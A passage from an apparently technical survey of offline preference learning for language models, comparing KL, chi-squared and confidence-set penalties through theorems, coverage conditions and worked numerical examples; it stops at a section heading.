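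The max–min policy avoids this. Against a fixed policy, an opponent who can mix r₁ and r₂ can't lower the value any further than one who must pick the worse of the two, so allowing mixtures leaves the max–min policy unchanged. By symmetry, the opponent's best mixture is the midpoint, which gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. The max–min policy is the softmax policy for this midpoint, shown in the last row of the table above, even though the midpoint isn't in the class. At n = 100 and β = 0.1, swapping the order raises the regularized value from about 0.43 in the max–min problem to about 0.52 in the min–max problem.

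If the class contains the midpoint and all the other mixtures, the fine-tuning loss works as intended. Among rewards that fit equally well, it selects the one whose best policy has the lowest value, which is the midpoint. It is also less affected by the single misleading comparison that led maximum likelihood to select r₂. If rare 1 appears once and loses to the safe response, then with α = 0.1 the selected reward moves only a third of the way from the midpoint to r₂, and its policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and rare 2 about 5%. Plain DPO with the same class would give rare 2 about 60% of the time.

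The two papers are compatible. Liu and colleagues state the condition they need, and Huang and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary. They disagree about whether language models meet it. A class of two rewards is about as far from convex as a class can be, whereas a large network can probably approximate the average of two rewards it can represent. How close the approximation is, and how much regret the remaining error causes, are empirical questions that neither theorem settles.

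Liu and colleagues also compared their method with DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4 preferred their method's answers 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and neither result alone is clear evidence of a difference between the methods. Both results are in the predicted direction, but imitating good answers might help for reasons that have little to do with pessimism.

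Huang and colleagues find it surprising that optimism, the opposite method, needs no convexity for learners that collect new comparisons as they train. An optimistic learner favors rewards that imply high value, so it tries uncertain responses and learns from the results. One explanation is that it maximizes over both rewards and policies, and two maximizations can always be swapped, which is not true of the minimum and maximum in pessimism.

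### Comparing the three approaches

| | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it penalizes | The average of log(π/π_ref) under π | The average of π/π_ref under π | Disagreement among rewards that fit the data |
| Guarantee on true reward | In the worst case, regret of order 1/log n or more for every β | Of order √(C^(π⋆)/n) at the best β | Of order 1/√n, with coverage of π⋆ measured through the reward class |
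| Main assumptions | Bounded rewards, and comparisons from π_ref | As for KL, plus a class that contains the right reward or policy | A class that contains the right reward; known features for the ellipsoid |
| Computation | Standard RLHF or DPO | A small change to DPO, though large ratios can make training unstable | Easy for linear rewards and very hard for networks; the fine-tuning shortcut needs a convex class |
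| Tuning | β of at least about R/log n for safety, which is too strong elsewhere | The best β depends on C^(π⋆) | The size of the set depends on n, δ and the class, but not on π⋆ |

Confidence sets have the better guarantee when rewards generalize from one response to another. Suppose π_ref writes plain answers, polite answers and answers with sources about equally often, but only 0.1% of its answers are both polite and sourced. Suppose also that the reward adds one amount for politeness and another for sources. Comparisons among the common answers determine both amounts, and therefore the reward of the rare combination. If v is the average feature list under π_ref, the width is about 1 for each common answer and about 2 for the rare one. A policy that always gives the rare answer has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, compared with about 3 for a policy that always gives one of the common answers.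 The chi-squared error bound grows with the square root of this coefficient, so the uncertainty it assigns to the rare answer is about 18 times that of a common one, when the true factor is 2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rival methods have tighter coverage conditions of this kind, and say that their own techniques appear unable to achieve them.

A confidence set, unlike either divergence, also doesn't need the comparisons to come from π_ref. Σ and K both describe the responses the judges saw, so the margins remain correct when another model wrote those responses, as with UltraFeedback.

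These advantages depend on the reward class being right. If judges like politeness and sources separately but find the combination tedious, an additive model will overestimate the combination's reward, and more comparisons among the common answers will only narrow the confidence set around the wrong value. A penalty based on the density ratio would still lower the combination's score because it is rare under the reference policy, however similar it is to common answers.

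## When success is measured by the KL-regularized objective

Several recent papers appear to contradict the claim that the KL penalty fails. Wu and colleagues fit a reward by maximum likelihood and return its softmax policy, without a margin, a confidence set or a second divergence. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimated reward without adjustment. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that it comes within ε of the best achievable value after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. A 1/√n guarantee would need a number proportional to 1/ε², so this rate is faster than any that χPO or a confidence set offers.

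Greedy sampling is the same learner that does badly at every β in the four-response problem. Both results are correct, but they use different measures of success, and the constant in front of 1/ε grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

### Regularized regret

Let J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), the true reward minus the penalty. Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall in J_β against the policy that maximizes it, which is the softmax policy π_r⋆ for the true reward. The algebra that produced the softmax policy shows that J_β(π) equals a constant minus β·KL(π ‖ π_r⋆), so the regularized regret of any policy π̂ is exactly

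β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_r⋆).

The learner's target is therefore a whole probability distribution, including the probabilities of poor responses. A stronger penalty also moves the target closer to π_ref, where the learner starts.

The four-response problem shows how much this measure can differ from true reward. Suppose again that n = 100, the true reward is r₁ and the fit returns r₂. The regularized regret then simplifies to the probability of the worthless response, rare 2, minus the probability of the excellent one, rare 1. The table gives direct calculations. Its last column is the true-reward regret of the target policy. A negative number there means the target earns more than the safe response.

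| β | e^(1/β) | Regularized regret | True regret of the learned policy against the safe response | True regret of the target policy against the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.15 | 790 | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| 0.22 | 94 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.017 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Regularized regret falls steadily as β rises, while true regret falls and then rises. At β = 1 the learner almost matches its target even though it fitted the wrong reward, but the target's reward is 0.18 lower than the safe response's. At β = 0.1 the target performs very well, but the learner does much worse than the target by either measure.

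### Automatic coverage and its price

The fast rate comes from the shape of J_β near its maximum. Let e = r̂ − r⋆ be the reward error, and let π_t be the softmax policy for the reward r⋆ + t·e, so that t = 0 gives the target and t = 1 gives the learned policy. Differentiating the regularized regret along this path and adding up the changes gives

regularized regret = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ t · (variance of e under π_t) dt.

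A small reward error moves the policy slightly, and because J_β is flat at its maximum, the resulting loss in J_β is proportional to the square of the error. Mean squared error falls like 1/n, so the regularized regret does too. True reward is linear in the policy, so the same error can reduce it by an amount proportional to the error itself, which falls only like 1/√n.

Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser version of this formula, in which the regularized regret is at most 1/β times the average of e² under π_t for some unknown t between 0 and 1. The data bound the average of e² under π_ref, not under π_t. But every reward on the path lies between 0 and 1, so the density ratio of every π_t to π_ref lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The data therefore cover every policy that the learner could return or pass through, and the average of e² under π_t is at most e^(1/β) times its average under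 π_ref.

With η = 1/β, their theorem for Bradley–Terry comparisons requires

6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate rewards and C measures how well the data cover π_ref itself. Their definition of C uses the frequencies in the actual dataset, and taken literally it would make C infinite whenever a possible response is missing. The proof, however, uses the distribution that generated the data, and C is then 1 if that distribution is π_ref. For two candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the requirement is about 8,900 comparisons at β = 1 and about six trillion at β = 0.1. The four-response failure at n = 100 and β = 0.1 is well within what the theorem permits.

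Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The four-response problem shows that greedy sampling cannot avoid it altogether. At β = 1/(2 log n), or n = e^(η/2), a wrong fit gives rare 2 almost half the time, so the regularized regret is close to 1/2, and the chance of a wrong fit does not shrink as n grows. The number of comparisons must therefore grow at least as fast as e^(η/2) in the worst case. Lowering the safe response's reward towards 0 raises this rate to nearly e^η. These rates come from a direct calculation, not a published lower bound, and they are still below the theorem's e^(2η). The paper's simulations do not help close the gap, because they set η = 1, where e^η is only 2.7, and the learner collects new comparisons as it goes.

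The same idea explains a second apparent contradiction. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a single-policy guarantee when preferences can be cyclic, because the data may not cover a policy's rivals. Wu and colleagues still get a 1/ε rate for general preferences. In their version, two policies compete, each with a KL penalty, so the strongest rival also stays within a factor of e^η of π_ref. Data from π_ref therefore cover it, although the bound for this case contains a factor of e^(8η).

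### Converting the guarantee to true reward

For any comparison policy π⋆, adding the penalties back gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ regularized regret of π̂ + β·KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

Suppose π⋆ always gives a response that π_ref gives half the time, such as the safe response. Its KL divergence from π_ref is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developers will accept a loss of at most 0.05 from the second term, β can be at most 0.05/ln 2 ≈ 0.072. At that value, η is about 13.9 and e^η is 2²⁰, or about one million. The factor in the theorem is closer to the square of e^η. Under the published bound, reducing the first term to 0.05 as well takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, even though the data cover π⋆ almost perfectly. Halving the accepted loss to 0.025 squares e^η, raising it to about a trillion.

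Shrinking β as the data grow does not avoid this. If β falls faster than order 1/log n, the exponential factor outgrows n, so the fast theorem gives only the 1/log n rate of the logarithmic schedule described earlier.

A developer who has fixed β for other reasons and wants the regularized optimum itself can use the 1/ε result directly. The KL penalty may be part of the goal if π_ref has qualities that the reward leaves out, such as fluency. But pessimism concerns errors in the reward, so the true reward is the right measure of whether the penalty provides it.

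### What pessimism adds to the penalty

The exponential factor arises because greedy sampling needs the data to cover every policy on the path between the target and the learned policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, remove the bound's dependence on that path by making the reward estimate pessimistic. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, uses noisy rewards, though they also extend the results to comparisons. It fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a margin from the estimate for each response, and returns the softmax policy for the reduced estimate.

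The margin is proportional to D(x,y). D² is the largest value, over pairs of candidate rewards, of their squared difference at (x,y) divided by their average squared difference under π_ref. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D² is one over the probability of that prompt and response in the data, and the margin behaves like the counting margin described earlier. If data on some responses also helps predict the rewards of others, D can be small even for a rare response.

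With high probability, the error e is then zero or negative for every response. As before, let π_t be the policies on the path, and let G(t) be the average of e² under π_t. Its derivative is

G′(t) = η · (covariance of e² and e under π_t).

When e is never positive, a larger e is one closer to zero, so e² falls as e rises. The covariance cannot be positive, G never increases along the path, and its largest value is at t = 0, the target policy. The regularized regret is therefore at most η times the average of e² under the target, and the data need to cover only that one policy. The number of samples is of order

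η·D²_target·log N/ε,

where D²_target is the average of D² under the target and N now measures the size of the reward class. There is no exponential factor.

The two-response problem shows why the sign of the error matters so much. Suppose a and b are equally good, π_ref gives b with probability 0.005, and β = 0.1. The target is then π_ref itself, and an error of size 1 on b gives an average e² of 0.005 under it, so the bound would be 0.05. If the learner underestimates b by 1, the regularized regret is about 0.0005, well inside the bound. If it overestimates b by 1, the learner answers b 99.1% of the time, and the regularized regret is 0.52, about a thousand times as large. Underestimating a response moves probability away from the error, and overestimating it moves probability towards the error. (All of the 0.52 is penalty, since b is as good as a. Regularized regret can overstate a loss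 of true reward as well as hide one.)

The earlier general regret argument yields only a 1/ε² rate here. The KL terms cancel in that argument, so it doesn't use the flatness of J_β near its maximum, and the resulting bound is proportional to the error instead of its square.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do without coverage. Their hard problem has two responses for each prompt, and π_ref gives the rare one with probability 1/C. They set the gap between the rewards so that it offsets this rarity, and the target gives each response about half the time. With η = 10 and C = 11, for example, the common response has reward 0.27 and the rare one has reward close to 0.5. The exact reward of the rare response is slightly above or slightly below 0.5, by an amount δ proportional to √(C/n) for a single prompt. About n/C noisy observations are too few to tell which, and guessing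 wrong costs an amount of order ηδ², or ηC/n. The number of samples must therefore be at least of order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·C·log N.

C, the worst-case density ratio of the target, is a multiplicative factor that pessimism cannot remove. The earlier bound could omit C and still hold because C never exceeds e^η.

### The sharp rates, and where the fast one stops

The upper and lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues use different measures of coverage, and their analysis of KL-PCB covers only penalties that are strong enough relative to the data. Ji and colleagues settle both matters for the case in which every response has its own reward. With S prompts, A possible responses to each, and C the worst-case density ratio of the target, the regularized regret of their counting version of KL-PCB is, up to logarithmic factors,

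- η·S·A·C/n if η is below about √(n/(S·A·C)),
- √(S·A·C/n) if η is above it.

The two expressions agree at the boundary, where both equal 1/η. Each regime has a proven lower bound that matches up to logarithms, so no algorithm can do much better. For example, take one prompt, four responses, C = 2 and n = 10,000, and ignore constants and logarithms. The boundary is at η ≈ 35, or β ≈ 0.03. At η = 10, the rate is 0.008. Beyond the boundary, the rate stays at about 0.028 however weak the penalty becomes.

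With a strong penalty, the learner has to match the target's probabilities on every response, so mistakes about many separate rewards add up. The curvature hardly matters when the penalty is weak, and the problem is then nearly the ordinary one of finding good responses. But even as the penalty goes to zero, the two problems differ when several responses tie for best. An ordinary learner may choose any of them, whereas the target spreads over all of them in proportion to π_ref. If π_ref is uniform and one third of the responses are best, the target has a density ratio of only 3, which looks like excellent coverage, yet the learner still has to find out which third is best. Ji and colleagues use such problems to show that the factor A belongs in the weak-penalty rate.

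These rates show that the exponential factor comes from greedy sampling, not from the KL-regularized objective. If the reward has a margin, the bound stays finite as β goes to zero. But C depends on the target, which depends on the true reward, and a weak penalty lets the target concentrate on whichever response is best. In the four-response problem at β = 0.1, the target gives rare 1 about 60% of the time, a density ratio of 119, so the theorem guarantees nothing at n = 100. A single-policy guarantee on true reward should still ensure that the learned policy matches the safe response.

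The slower argument supplies this promise. None of its steps requires the comparison policy to be the target. If b(x,y) is the margin, it gives, for every π⋆,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·(average of b under π⋆) + β·KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

When β is of order 1/√n or smaller, the right-hand side falls as 1/√n and depends on coverage only through π⋆. So this argument, though too loose for the regularized objective, is the useful one for true reward. The faster argument applies only to a single target policy.

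### Strongly convex penalties need no coverage condition

Zhao and colleagues show that with a chi-squared penalty, order η/ε samples are enough for the corresponding regularized objective, without pessimism in the reward or any condition on coverage. They also prove a matching lower bound. The result holds for every divergence whose function f is strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises at a rate of at least some α > 0 everywhere, and the bound is then proportional to η/(α·ε). KL does not meet this condition because its slope rises at a rate of 1/z, where z is the density ratio, and this rate approaches zero at large ratios, where the policy has moved far from the data.

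The reason lies in how strongly each policy reacts to a change in one reward. Under a KL penalty, raising the estimate of a response by a small amount raises its probability by that amount times π(1 − π)/β. Once the policy has started to favor a response, it reacts to further errors on it in proportion to the response's new probability, which may be thousands of times the old one. Under a penalty of β·C^π, the reaction is at most π_ref/(2β) times the change, however likely the response has become. Errors therefore count in proportion to π_ref, the distribution under which the fit is accurate. Writing MSE for the average of e² under π_ref, the regularized regret is at most

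MSE/(4β),

the same expression as the largest remainder a chi-squared penalty leaves. In the four-response problem at β = 0.1, with the wrong fit, MSE is 0.01 and the limit is 0.025. The actual regularized regret is 0.022, against 0.60 for KL.

Zhao and colleagues tested this contrast in simulations and on MNIST, where the prompt was an image of a handwritten digit and the responses were the ten digits. They compared a uniform reference policy with one that chose the digit 0 more than half the time. Under KL, regret differed considerably between the two until the sample was large, while under chi-squared the difference disappeared with far fewer samples. They measured only regularized regret, so the experiments test the theorems but not whether the penalty is safe.

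"No coverage condition" does not mean that a learner can match any policy in true reward. The regularized target stays near π_ref when the penalty is strong, and a policy that earns much more by going further is simply not the target. Coverage comes back with the conversion, because the penalty on π⋆ has to be added:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ MSE/(4β) + β·(C^(π⋆) − 1).

At the best β, the right-hand side is √(MSE·(C^(π⋆) − 1)), which is the single-policy rate again. So the theorem leads to a guarantee on true reward, but only if β shrinks as the dataset grows, and the bound depends on how well the data cover π⋆.

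The conversion has the same form for both penalties, but a small β multiplies MSE by far more with KL than with chi-squared. For the safe response discussed earlier, a penalty of 0.05 allows β to be 0.05 with chi-squared, and the bound multiplies MSE by 5. With KL, the same penalty gives a β of 0.072, and the path formula with the density-ratio limit multiplies MSE by e^(1/β)/(2β), or about seven million.

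### The forward KL penalty

Some training methods use the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages log(π_ref/π) over responses from π_ref. For this penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* proves a 1/ε rate here too, for a learner that subtracts a margin from its estimated rewards. With a separate reward for each response, the number of samples is of order η·C²·S·A/ε. The lower bound in the paper is of order η·S·A/ε and uses a uniform reference policy, so it is not known whether the factor C² is necessary. As with reverse KL, the rate slows to 1/ε² when the penalty becomes weak.

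The sign argument does not carry over. Along the path from the target to the learned policy, the derivative now depends on a weighted third moment of the error around its mean, which can have either sign even if no reward is overestimated. The paper replaces the path with two expressions for the regret. One is exact and measures how far π̂ is from the target. The other is an upper bound, the average error times the change in probability. A standard inequality splits that product into the exact expression plus a squared-error term, so that twice the regret is at most the regret plus the squared-error term. Subtracting the regret from both sides leaves

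regularized regret ≤ 2η · average under π_ref of (π_target/π_ref)²·e².

C² comes from squaring the density ratio. The final step still requires pessimism because the inequality that produces the squared error holds only for errors of one sign.

The forward KL penalty guards against reward errors less than reverse KL does, because the penalty for moving onto a rare response hardly depends on how rare the response is. A fast rate for this objective is not evidence that the penalty itself guards against these errors. The table shows how often each policy answers b, calculated directly for the earlier example in which the two responses are equally good, with b's reward overestimated by 1 and β = 0.1.

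| Probability of b under π_ref | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 90% | 99% | 3% |
| 0.00005 | 90% | 52% | 0.03% |
| 0.0000005 | 90% | 1% | 0.0003% |

Reverse KL suppresses b once b is rare enough, as its logarithmic threshold implies. The forward-KL policy answers b about 90% of the time however rare b is, because forward KL only requires it to keep enough probability on the responses that π_ref favors. Without a pessimistic reward, forward KL offers almost no protection against errors on unseen responses.

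### True reward, but for a different policy

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, again measures regret in true reward and reports a still faster rate. Kang fits the reward as in greedy sampling and defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. After n comparisons of responses from π_ref, the expected regret is of order e^(−cn) for some constant c, so log(1/ε) comparisons, up to a constant factor, are enough to reduce it to ε.

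That response comes from a policy with no KL penalty. The tuned softmax policy may seldom produce it, and a developer would have to search for it by scoring many candidates. The theorem therefore concerns how quickly the best response can be identified from comparisons. It cannot show that the KL penalty provides pessimism, because the offline measure does not depend on the penalty's strength.

The rate also depends on the strong assumption that every reward in the learner's class has a unique best response to almost every prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. Once the fit is accurate enough to exclude rewards with the wrong best response, the regret is exactly zero, and the chance that the fit is not yet that accurate falls exponentially. Kang defends the margin as a difference that users could reliably notice. But the assumption covers every candidate reward, not just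 the true one, and it rules out most convex classes, because if two rewards in a class prefer different responses, some weighted average of them produces a tie. Linear rewards with freely varying weights therefore generally fail the condition, as does the kind of class for which Liu and colleagues justify DPO with a fine-tuning loss.

The class of r₁ and r₂ in the four-response problem satisfies it, since each reward has a single winner that leads the safe response by 1/2. If each rare response has a fixed probability of 1/(2m), the chance that neither has appeared after k comparisons is (1 − 1/m)^(2k). This chance falls exponentially in k, but at a rate of only about 2/m. It drops below 1% after about 230 comparisons for m = 100, and after about 230,000 for m = 100,000. Until then, the learner may rank the worthless response first and lose a full point of reward. The exponential rate holds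 for each fixed problem, but poor coverage can make its constant c arbitrarily small, and a single-policy guarantee has to hold across all such problems at once.

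## Coverage conditions under which the KL penalty is enough

In the four-response problem, the KL penalty fails because of two responses that π_ref hardly ever gives. A KL-regularized learner can do well if no such responses exist, or if the learned policy does not move onto them. Several papers make assumptions of this kind, which differ in how many policies π_ref has to cover. Developers could check only some of these assumptions on a real model.

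### Coverage of every policy

Song and colleagues state the strongest coverage condition, global coverage, which requires a number C such that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y. A policy that always gives response y has a ratio of 1/π_ref(y|x) for that response. If every policy is a candidate, the condition therefore requires π_ref(y|x) ≥ 1/C for every response.

Under global coverage, the all-policy guarantee applies, so a learner succeeds even without a KL penalty to provide pessimism. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the overestimate of π̂'s value and the underestimate of π⋆'s value are each at most √(C·ε²). The regret is at most their sum, which falls as 1/√n.

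Long responses make C enormous. Probabilities sum to one, so C is at least the number of possible responses, which exceeds 10⁹³⁹ for 200-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. C can still be large when the candidate policies are restricted. If every candidate must keep each token's probability within a factor of 1.1 of its value under π_ref, the ratio for a whole response can still reach 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, because the per-token ratios multiply. Bringing √(C/n) down to 0.1 would then take about 19 billion comparisons.

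The average probability ratio between the new policy and π_ref can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose π_ref divides its probability evenly between two tokens at each of 200 steps, and the new policy gives them 55% and 45%. The KL divergence is 0.005 per token and 1.0 for the whole response. The coverage coefficient C^π, which is the average ratio under the new policy, is 1.01 per token and 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 for the whole response. The maximum ratio of 190 million occurs only when the response repeats the favored token 200 times, which the new policy almost never does. But an unrestricted learner could choose that token every time, and both C^π and the maximum ratio would then be 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰.

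Global coverage fails for a given C if the reference policy gives even one response a probability below 1/C. A string of random tokens has a probability that low for any useful C, so no real language model satisfies the condition.

### Coverage inside a KL ball

Song and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, called local coverage. It requires that every policy whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most κ have density ratios below some number C_κ.

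Two-stage RLHF stays inside such a ball if its learned rewards are bounded. Suppose no learned reward exceeds R′ in size. The learned policy scores at least as well as π_ref on the learner's own objective, and the average learned rewards of the two policies differ by at most 2R′. The penalty β·KL can therefore be no larger than 2R′, which gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

With κ set to this value, Theorem 4.2 bounds the regularized regret by a constant times C_κ·√ε². The proof repeats the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with C_κ as the limit on density ratios. The bound still needs the usual conversion to true reward.

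The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on C_κ, and even a small ball can contain policies with huge density ratios when a response is rare. The table shows how often a policy in a ball of radius 0.1 can give a response b.

| Probability of b under π_ref | Highest probability of b inside the ball | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6.2% | 12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.47% | 4.7 billion |
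| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.093% | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be as large as e^(κ/q) for a response to which the new policy gives probability q, so they assume that C_κ is reasonably small.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the argument above gives a radius of 10. If every policy is a candidate, local coverage with any C below e¹⁰, or about 22,000, is then the same as global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability below 1/C. Another policy can make that response slightly more than C times as likely at a KL cost of at most about log C, which is less than 10. That policy is in the ball and violates the local condition. The local condition is weaker than global coverage only if the network or the training procedure rules out most of the policies in the ball, especially those that move a lot of probability onto one rare response.

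The KL penalty is also averaged over prompts, so a large divergence on a rare prompt adds little to it. On a prompt that comes up once in a thousand times, a policy can reach a KL divergence of 100 and add only 0.1 to the average.

Large density ratios do not always mean large losses, however. In the last row of the table, an error of 1 on b can raise the policy's learned value by only 0.00093. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove an inequality that makes this precise. They apply it to pre-training, but it holds for any two distributions. For a tuned policy π, the probability of drawing a response whose density ratio is N or more is at most

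KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(log N − 1), for N above e.

For the second row of the table, this gives 1.2%, almost exactly the true value.

The inequality leads to a bound that needs no assumption about C_κ. Responses with ratios below N contribute at most √(N·ε²) to the overstatement, by Cauchy–Schwarz. The others contribute at most their probability times the largest possible error, A. For any policy in the ball,

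overstatement ≤ √(N·ε²) + A·κ/(log N − 1).

N can grow with the data, but it must grow more slowly than 1/ε² for the first term to shrink. The second term therefore falls only as 1/log n. This rate comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem, and matches the slow rate in the earlier analysis of bounded rewards. The local coverage condition improves the rate to 1/√n.

Song and colleagues conjectured that coverage of a single policy, a weaker condition than theirs, would not be enough because KL is too weak to induce pessimism. Huang and colleagues confirmed this with a lower bound for the usual 1/√n guarantee.

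Developers can check part of the local condition. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that unlabeled responses from the current policy are enough to estimate its KL divergence from π_ref, but that a limit on KL does not guarantee a limit on the density ratio. Sampling is a poor way to find the largest ratio. If a policy gives b with probability 1.2%, 100 samples will miss it about 30% of the time, and samples from one policy cannot describe all the others in the ball.

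### Why an offline loss may not keep the policy in the ball

DPO lacks the step that keeps two-stage RLHF inside the KL ball. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, of which π_ref can produce only the first two. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is too low by a small amount s on both. Their probabilities are then multiplied by e^(−s/β), and the missing probability, 1 − e^(−s/β), goes to the third response. For s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 9.5%. Because π_ref never produces the third response, the KL divergence of π from π_ref is infinite for any s > 0.

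According to Proposition 4.1, DPO's policy can have a value of minus infinity, where the value includes the KL penalty. The loss of true reward in the example is at most 9.5% of the reward range, and it shrinks as s does. But comparisons alone would not keep s small, because the DPO loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence from π_ref is finite, but the same failure can still take it far from π_ref. Suppose response b has probability 10⁻⁹ under π_ref and never appears in the data. A policy that gives b probability one half, and halves the probability of every other response, has the same DPO loss as π_ref but a KL divergence of 9.7 from it. An on-policy penalty would reflect the change immediately, because b makes up half of the policy's samples and each sample of b adds about 20β to the penalty.

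Song and colleagues therefore combine the DPO loss with a reverse KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). On a summarization task, it reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69 to 49 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Even the lower figures are far too large for the coverage theorems to be informative. By Jensen's inequality, C^π is at least e^KL, so a divergence of 27 implies a coverage coefficient of at least 500 billion. The responses were at most 53 tokens long, so an average divergence of about 0.5 per token is enough to reach 27. Yet GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to DPO's by a few percentage points, and neither model collapsed. In some cases, the danger must therefore be smaller than density ratios imply, presumably because what the reward model learns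 from common responses carries over to rare ones.

A simulation by Song and colleagues supports this explanation. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers, made the reward a weighted sum of those numbers, and collected comparisons among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they repeated the DPO experiment with unrelated responses, DPO still raised the probability of unseen responses but could favor bad ones over good ones. As with confidence sets, coverage of the features can replace coverage of the responses if the reward has the assumed form. Developers can measure feature coverage, but they cannot confirm that the assumed form holds for responses nobody has judged.

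### What the base model has to supply

A much weaker requirement is that π_ref covers one good policy. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this requirement for a learner that can choose which responses to have scored. They assume softmax policies with rewards linear in d features and measure regularized regret. Their coverage coefficient, C below, is the worst-case density ratio of the best policy for the regularized objective.

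Such a learner does not need good coverage to use its data efficiently. XPO, an earlier algorithm, adds an exploration bonus to DPO and needs only about d²/ε² scored responses to bring the regularized regret down to ε, whatever C is. But nobody has shown how to carry out its optimization efficiently.

Foster and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary for efficient computation. Their Theorem 2.1 gives every algorithm two options. It can have at least one eighth as many responses scored as there are possible responses, or it must draw from the model a number of responses of order at least

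min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) ).

In the proof, the algorithm must find one good response that π_ref rarely gives. It can either draw about C responses from π_ref until the good one appears or search the d-dimensional space of possible weights, which takes exponentially long.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs a number of draws that scales as C times a polynomial in the other quantities. It first draws many pairs of responses from π_ref and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover well. It then samples from softmax policies and scores the results, but sets the estimated reward gap between two responses to zero wherever the initial pairs leave it too uncertain.

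This truncation matters for the KL penalty because the softmax policy for a wrong reward can have a far larger density ratio than the target policy, even when π_ref covers the target well. Truncation brings the ratio back to about C for most prompts. SpannerSampling keeps the KL penalty and can collect new scores, but its guarantee still depends on treating uncertainty explicitly.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a barrier in the number of reward queries as well. If the reward depends only on the outcome, any algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many queries to improve substantially on the base model. Foster and colleagues avoid this barrier by assuming linear rewards, so scores for some responses provide information about others.

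When a program can check answers, developers can partly test whether π_ref covers a good policy by sampling responses and counting the correct ones, though a limited sample may contain none. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that weighting the sampled responses more accurately cannot make up for good responses that were never sampled. Without an automatic checker, developers would have to rely on human judges or on the learned reward, whose errors are the original problem.

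Chen and colleagues explain why a base model might cover good responses at all. They define the coverage profile as the probability that a response drawn from the training distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. A low value means that the model rarely neglects the kinds of response in its training data. For a finite class of |Π| models that contains the training distribution, Theorem 4.1 bounds the profile of the maximum-likelihood model by a constant times

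log|Π|/(n·log N) + [log M + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and M is the number of models needed to approximate every log-probability in the class to within order log N.

Neither term explicitly contains the response length, but the KL divergence from the training distribution to the model can grow with it. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which this divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the number of tokens. A single kind of response to which the model wrongly assigns almost no probability can dominate the KL divergence, but it adds at most its own probability to the coverage profile.

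This result concerns the responses in the training data. If those responses include good answers, the base model will tend to cover them, as a single-policy guarantee requires. But a learner with only a KL penalty also needs the base model to cover the responses it might wrongly favor. Training on good text does not provide this coverage and may make bad responses rarer.

Developers usually cannot compute the coverage profile because they don't know the probabilities under the training distribution, unless the model was trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues also propose a tournament for choosing among saved versions of a model. It compares each version with every other version, counting the held-out examples to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability. It then picks the version whose highest count is lowest. In their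 graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version with the lowest training loss may not be the best one to tune.

### Coverage can improve or collapse during training

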